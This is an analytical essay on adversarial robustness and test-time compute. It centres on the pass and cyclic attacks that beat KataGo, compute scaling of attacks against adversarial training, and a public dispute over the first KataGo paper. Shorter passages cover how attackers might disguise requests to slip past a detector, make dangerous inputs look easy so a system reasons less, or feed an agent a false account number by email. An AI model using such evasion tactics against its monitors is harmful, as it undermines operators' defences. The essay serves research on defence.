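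An attacker can also save compute by preparing the attack on a small model instead of the large victim. Texts that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to the much larger Qwen3-8B. The success rate levelled off with further optimisation and stayed well below 50% throughout the ten steps they allowed. An attack can therefore need little compute to reach 15% but be unable to reach 50%, so the choice of success rate can completely change the comparison.

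Howe and colleagues compared the compute used for attack and defence over a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. To vary the defence, they changed the models' size and the amount of adversarial training, not the amount of test-time search.

Against models with and without this training, attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of attack compute. On such a line with slope $q$, a low success rate grows in proportion to compute raised to the power $q$. If $q=0.5$, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as much compute to go from 0.1% to about 1%. (This slope describes success at a fixed defence, so it differs from the slope $k$ of the equal-success line.)

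Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. Adversarial training was more reliable. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. To reach the same robustness, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more compute.

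Howe and colleagues then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attacks would succeed more often if both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. But for larger models, the lines shifted towards more attack compute and less defence compute. If this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from one kind of defence and a few attacks, and an attack that needs less compute could prove it wrong.

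These slopes can't be used to predict what extra reasoning or search would achieve, because the compute is split differently between one-off training and repeated use. The defender does adversarial training once and can spread that compute over every later decision. The attacker in this comparison uses compute repeatedly, because Howe and colleagues optimise the attack separately for each input and count the compute per input. With the cyclic attack, by contrast, the attacker trains once and then needs little compute to play, while KataGo uses compute to search at every move.

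### Extra compute for selected decisions

An operator can save money by using extra compute only on some decisions. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small network that divides a fixed average budget among inputs, using features that take little compute to calculate. The goal is to maximise overall performance, which isn't the same as resisting attacks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when such systems estimate difficulty poorly, they may waste compute on easy inputs and stop too early on hard ones. An attacker could deliberately make a system stop too early by making a dangerous input look easy.

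In the first case of the cost example, suppose that a detector selects 5% of requests for longer reasoning and catches 90% of the attacks. If longer reasoning again cuts success from 20% to 2%, the overall success rate is

$$0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 20\%=3.8\%$$

The defender's compute falls from 10 million units to 0.5 million, plus the compute needed to run the detector on every request. The defender may then use less compute than the attacker. But if attackers learn to disguise their requests and the detector catches only 20% of them, the attack's success rate rises to 16.4%.

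It can be hard to detect when to search more, as Go shows. A rule that adds search when KataGo's estimated chance of winning drops would often act too late against the cyclic attack. In games KataGo loses to this attack, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its last chance to save the game came six to eight moves before the capture on average. A rule that looks for rings could act sooner, but it would miss attacks that don't use them. It also wouldn't help in the positions that KataGo misplayed even with a billion visits.

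High stakes may be easier to detect than an attack. An operator can list actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or deleting files, and require an AI agent to reason longer before taking any of them. This works against unfamiliar attacks too, because the action triggers the longer reasoning no matter how the attacker caused it. But the operator has to know which actions are dangerous, and even a message that looks routine can leak a secret. The agent may also have made its mistake earlier, when it was reasoning less. If it has already accepted a false account number from an email, it may reason carefully about a payment and still send the money to the attacker.

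The low-compute setting needs its own safety tests. *SafeDepth* (2026) examined models that save compute by varying which layers they use for each token. These models could lose much of the original model's safety behaviour while performing well on ordinary tasks, and using more layers didn't always make them safer. An operator who checked only ordinary performance could miss this loss, and an attacker who avoids triggering the extra compute will always face the low-compute setting.

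## Whether a falling curve makes an attack less significant

Whether an operator can dismiss an attack because extra search lowers its success rate depends on why the attack mattered. It might threaten a system that people use, reveal a defect in the network behind that system, or provide evidence on whether AI systems become robust as they gain ability or compute.

### Threat, defect and evidence about scaling

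The threat to a deployed system depends on how often the best available attack works at the operator's compute budget. If no available attack works at that budget, the threat is small, even if the same attacks always succeed at a tenth of it. Success at smaller budgets matters only if an attacker can reduce the victim's budget or find another operator who uses a smaller one.

A defect in the network remains when the search budget rises, because KataGo's weights are the same at every budget. If the network rates a lost position as a 99.5% win, that rating is wrong even if search later corrects it. But how quickly the attack's success rate falls with more search gives some idea of how far the error extends. If a few visits are enough to stop an attack, the search soon reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly or that the rules of the game decide. If an attack survives millions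 of visits, the network's evaluations are probably wrong across a large part of the tree.

An error in KataGo's policy output can matter less than one in its value output. The policy output only suggests moves to the search, so a bad suggestion that the search always rejects just wastes a little compute. But a search seldom reaches the end of the game, so it has to rely on the value output's estimates of the positions where it stops.

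If the best-attack curve dropped steeply, more compute would make the victim safer without any new training. The curve of a single attack supports that conclusion only weakly, since a better attack may exist. The victim's general ability also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic attack causes severe mistakes that a human would avoid, at budgets where KataGo plays far better than any human. The attack therefore counts against the idea that superhuman play brings at least human-level robustness, even though its win rate falls with more search.

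### The dispute over the first KataGo paper

The first version of the KataGo study appeared in November 2022, before the cyclic attack existed, and its adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Synced (2022), a technology news site, reported that the adversary won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 50% against KataGo at 64 visits. It also reported that people in the machine learning and Go communities questioned the results. Much of the argument took place in a Reddit thread started by the user xutw21, where Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper, answered critics.

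Many Go players objected to the scoring rules. One of them, Kellin Pelrine, first thought the attack exploited the researchers' interpretation of the rules rather than the program itself. After Gleave explained how KataGo scored games in training, Pelrine accepted that this interpretation didn't fully explain the attack. Pelrine, a Go expert, later joined the project and beat KataGo by hand.

Another objection does not depend on the scoring rules. A commenter, whose posts survive only where Gleave quoted them, complained that the researchers had broken one component and drawn conclusions about the whole system. On this view, KataGo's network is meant to guide a search, and removing the search removes a safeguard, so failures in strange positions are unsurprising. The user PC_Screen argued that half a second of search per move would be enough to make KataGo immune, since an inexpensive graphics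 card runs about 200 visits a second.

Gleave called the component objection fair and agreed that the attack needed testing against more search. Gleave said the attack's win rate dropped to about 10% above 100 visits, but gave two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. Some people run KataGo without search, including on the public Go server KGS, where such bots regularly beat strong players. Other well-known systems also had no search, such as OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. Gleave was also unsure whether search had made KataGo robust or had only made the weakness harder to exploit, as some defences for image classifiers had done by hiding gradients.

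The two sides also disagreed about what the network should have learned in training. KataGo's policy output learns to predict the moves that its own search selects, so Gleave expected the network alone to play about as well as an earlier version of KataGo with search. The user ummicantthinkof1 replied that search can keep the network from learning. Suppose that during training the search evaluates a pass, finds that the opponent could then pass and win, and selects another move. KataGo never plays the losing pass, so no training game shows what happens after it. The network can keep this weakness indefinitely because the search always prevents the mistake.

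This explanation suits the pass attack but doesn't fully account for the cyclic attack. If it did, the cyclic attack should stop working once KataGo searches as much as it did in training, but that attack still works.

Gleave asked the critic whether a win against a victim with 600 visits would be convincing, or whether the victim would need 10,000 to 100,000. The user icosaplex, who wrote as KataGo's primary author, said that self-play used about 1,500 visits for the moves that went into the training data, and that serious matches used millions or tens of millions per move. icosaplex wouldn't have been surprised if someone could scale the attack up to beat a victim with 1,500 visits.

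icosaplex thought a different experiment would be at least as informative as more search. KataGo's developers could train it on positions from the attack, freeze it, and see whether a slightly altered attack still worked. When researchers later ran experiments much like this, retrained adversaries beat the new networks too.

### How the claimed win rate changed

The paper's versions report different win rates against KataGo with search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an abstract for a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, claimed more than 80%. An abstract with the same title for a workshop on machine learning safety claimed more than 50%. By 2023, the title referred to superhuman Go programs instead of professional-level ones, and the claimed win rate was more than 97%.

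| Version | How the adversary wins | Claimed win rate with search | KataGo's budget |
|---|---|---:|---|
| First version, November 2022 | KataGo passes too early | Over 50% | 64 visits |
| Safety workshop abstract | KataGo passes too early | Over 50% | "Near-superhuman" |
| Reinforcement learning workshop abstract | KataGo passes too early | Over 80% | "Near-superhuman" |
| 2023 paper | Captures a ring | Over 97% | 4,096 visits |

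Between 2022 and 2023 the researchers switched to a different attack and raised KataGo's budget by a factor of 64, so these figures don't show one attack getting steadily better. The difference between 50% and 80% is impossible to interpret, because neither workshop abstract gives the number of visits. The 80% could reflect a better adversary, a lower budget or both.

The 2022 figures also don't match those for the pass attack in the 2023 paper. That adversary, trained only against KataGo without search, won no games against KataGo at 32 visits or more. The 2022 win rate of over 50% at 64 visits must therefore come from a different adversary or set-up, so early passing was exploitable at higher budgets than the 2023 curve suggests. Even for a single type of mistake, the budget at which an attack stops working depends on which adversary the researchers tested.

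### The argument for dismissing an attack

Critics of the first paper did not all make the same argument, but a full version of the case for dismissing an attack would run as follows:

1. The attack's success rate falls as the victim's budget grows.
2. Operators use a large budget.
3. At that budget, the attack's success rate is close to zero.
4. No other attack within an attacker's means does much better there.
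5. The success rate that remains is tolerable.
6. Therefore the attack is unimportant.

The first premise is less important to the argument than it seems. If someone has measured a success rate near zero at the operator's budget, it makes no difference whether the rate was higher at smaller budgets. The decline matters only when nobody has tested the operator's budget and the third premise is an extrapolation. In that case the argument is no stronger than the extrapolation, and the win rates for the cyclic attack are consistent with very different curves beyond the highest budget tested.

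Operators' search budgets vary widely. The match budgets icosaplex described are out of reach for most users. On PC_Screen's graphics card, KataGo makes about 2,000 visits in ten seconds, so ten million would take nearly 14 hours per move. Some KGS bots don't search. One of the researchers, who had little experience of Go, copied the pass adversary's strategy and beat such a bot by 18.5 points under the computer rules. The win required a setting that makes KataGo pass more readily, and the bot would presumably have won under human scoring. Still, a budget that looks artificial in an experiment can be an operator's normal setting.

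When search budgets vary, an average success rate can understate the danger. Suppose 90% of a program's copies search enough to always defeat an attack, and the other 10% don't search and always lose to it. An attacker who picks targets at random succeeds 10% of the time, but one who can find out which copies don't search can attack only those and succeed every time.

The third premise is true of the 2023 pass attack at any budget above 32 visits, but not of the cyclic attack, which won most of its games even at 10 million visits.

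Dismissing one particular attack doesn't require the fourth premise. The pass adversary is harmless to an operator who always uses 1,000 visits, whatever other adversaries exist. But people usually want to know whether the victim is safe, and that depends mostly on the fourth premise. It is also the hardest premise to support, because it covers attacks that nobody has built yet. In November 2022, a reader could reasonably have believed that a few hundred visits protected KataGo, but the cyclic attack refuted this within a few months. The adversary a9 refuted a similar belief about the hardened network v9, which a reader might have formed after seeing two other attacks fail at 4,096 visits.

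Whether the remaining success rate is tolerable depends on the stakes. If an operator can accept an expected loss of $L$ per day, attackers make $n$ attempts per day and each success costs $H$, the highest tolerable success rate is

$$s_{\max}=\frac{L}{nH}$$

A Go server can tolerate a bot that loses one game in a hundred to a trick. But if an agent that handles payments faces 1,000 attempted attacks a day and loses $1,000 to each success, an operator who can accept losing $100 a day can tolerate a success rate of only 0.01%. Confirming that rate would take about 37,000 attempts without a single success. The formula also treats the number of attempts, $n$, as fixed, although attackers may try more often once they learn that an attack sometimes works.

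Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the threat to this operator. The network still has the defect, so the threat returns if someone runs the same weights with less search, for example on a phone. A researcher studying whether self-play produces robust networks also learns something from the attack, whatever the victim's search budget.

### Unlimited search defeats every attack

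In the thread, Gleave acknowledged that some amount of search must be enough to make KataGo robust, because Monte Carlo tree search converges as the number of samples goes to infinity. That argument applies equally to every attack on every Go program, so it doesn't count against this one in particular.

Go has no chance or hidden information, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions ensures that every game ends. A player who could search every line of such a game to its end would play perfectly, leaving no mistakes for an adversary to exploit. The pass attack, the cyclic attack and any future attack must therefore fail against unlimited search, so failing there can't make one attack less serious than another.

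The same reasoning would imply that no network has any defects. Even a program with an untrained network would play perfectly if it could search the whole game, because it would never need the network's output, but the network would still be flawed.

No real budget comes close to this limit. Attacks differ in how much search it takes to stop them, and by that measure the cyclic attack is far more serious than the pass attack.

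### Choosing a budget to judge by

Researchers should settle Gleave's question about which search budget would be convincing before they run an experiment. Otherwise, critics can ask for a larger budget after every successful attack, and researchers can pick whichever budget makes their attack look strong. KataGo has three natural candidate budgets, and a successful attack shows something different at each.

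| Reference budget | Visits per move | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman threshold | About 128 | KataGo can beat the best humans and still have the weakness |
| Self-play training | About 1,500 | Search during training may not correct the mistake |
| Match play | 80,000 to tens of millions | The weakness remains when operators search as much as they can |

The superhuman threshold is easy to explain to people who don't follow computer Go, but it is the least certain of the three. No human has played enough games against KataGo at each budget to measure it. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, then estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of matches between programs. This method assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a program which beats a strong opponent will do even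 better against a weaker one, but that isn't true of the paper's own adversary. The estimate may still be accurate for ordinary games, but it applies to only one network, since a stronger network would surpass the best humans with fewer visits.

icosaplex raised a related objection to the description of 64 visits as "near-superhuman". If 64 visits are barely enough to match the best humans in familiar positions, KataGo should need more in positions it has never seen, and the attack deliberately creates such positions. The objection is reasonable as a warning about how to read the 2022 result. But it also concedes that a strength rating from ordinary games doesn't describe how a program plays under attack.

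The training budget also matters because an attack that works above it may have found a mistake that more self-play of the same kind wouldn't fix. If KataGo chooses a losing move in self-play even after 1,500 visits, the policy output learns to imitate that move. The value output learns from the result of the game, which would normally expose the mistake. But KataGo is playing both sides, and if its search misses the danger to a ring it owns, it may also miss the chance to capture one. The game then ends as if the ring had been safe, and the training data reinforce the error.

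Testing an attack at match search budgets is the strictest test and the best way to judge the threat to a tournament program. It is a poor standard for everyone else, because using it would mean dismissing weaknesses that affect nearly all ordinary users. The cyclic attack passes all three tests.

### Why winning one game in 29 can matter

A low success rate can still be strong evidence of a defect if the attacker has no other way to win. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

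According to FAR AI's *Transfer*, a page about the experiment, ELF OpenGo used as many visits per move as it had in its matches against top professionals, and a stronger network.

If a strong professional had won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo, nobody would suspect a defect. That win rate corresponds to an Elo rating about 576 points below the program's. Under Wang and colleagues' assumption, ELF OpenGo is rated at least 4,245, so the player would be rated at least about 3,670. This is above 3,419, which they treat as roughly the level of the world's top 100. By this measure, the adversary would be one of the best players in the world.

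The adversary loses to amateurs. The researchers let the public play against it on KGS for a month, and novices beat it there too. A player that weak should practically never beat ELF OpenGo, so even a few wins need an explanation other than playing strength. The winning margins are consistent with a collapse by the victim. FAR AI shows two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections, so the adversary ended up with practically the whole board.

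The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot describe this non-transitive relation, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. The adversary's 97.3% win rate would place it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is at least 500 points above the best human. Those ratings would imply that the world's best player beats the adversary in fewer than one game in 600.

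Researchers can tell an exploit from stronger play by testing the attacker against other opponents that KataGo beats. A stronger Go player should beat them too, while an exploiter may not. Win rate against KataGo alone can be misleading. A better Go program might win 90% of its games against KataGo without revealing any particular weakness, whereas an adversary that can't beat a novice reveals one even if it wins only 3.5%.

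Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so cycles should be common among beginners and rare among experts. If this held without exception, a program stronger than every human would rarely lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. KataGo is a counterexample, but one cycle doesn't show how common cycles are among strong programs.

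The low transfer rates are weaker evidence of how easily someone could beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, because the adversary had never trained against either program. Humans have also used the cyclic attack against both, as well as against FineArt and Sai. An attacker could therefore study an open program and use the same weakness against one whose network is secret.

### Where search deserves credit

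For someone who runs KataGo with a few hundred visits per move, the critics of the first paper were largely right. Its attack rarely worked at that budget, and half a second of computing was an easy remedy. An attack that works only at budgets nobody uses poses little direct threat, and a developer with limited time should deal with other attacks first.

Search also helped against the attack it did not stop. Wang and colleagues conclude that search can improve robustness but won't produce fully robust agents on its own. Unlike adversarial training, search needs no examples of the attack.

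icosaplex went further and suspected that no broadly general solution exists without something like search, meaning any process that spends extra computation checking a first impression. People misread optical illusions at a glance and often correct themselves after a second or two. A person who must react instantly to an entirely unfamiliar situation will often react badly too. On this view, testing a network without search is like judging people only by their reflexes.

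Gleave was sympathetic but doubted that the remedy would work for every system. Some games have many more possible moves per turn than Go, which limits how far ahead a program can look. In many real situations, a system can't predict the results of its actions reliably enough to search through them.

Search has limits in Go even without an attacker. icosaplex described an opening pattern called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which produces so many rare positions that several strong programs misjudged it. Experienced players learned to exploit those programs. KataGo copes with the pattern because its developers added variations chosen by humans to the training data. icosaplex also estimated that about once every couple of professional games, KataGo or another program misses an important tactic that the human players saw, even with tens of thousands of visits.
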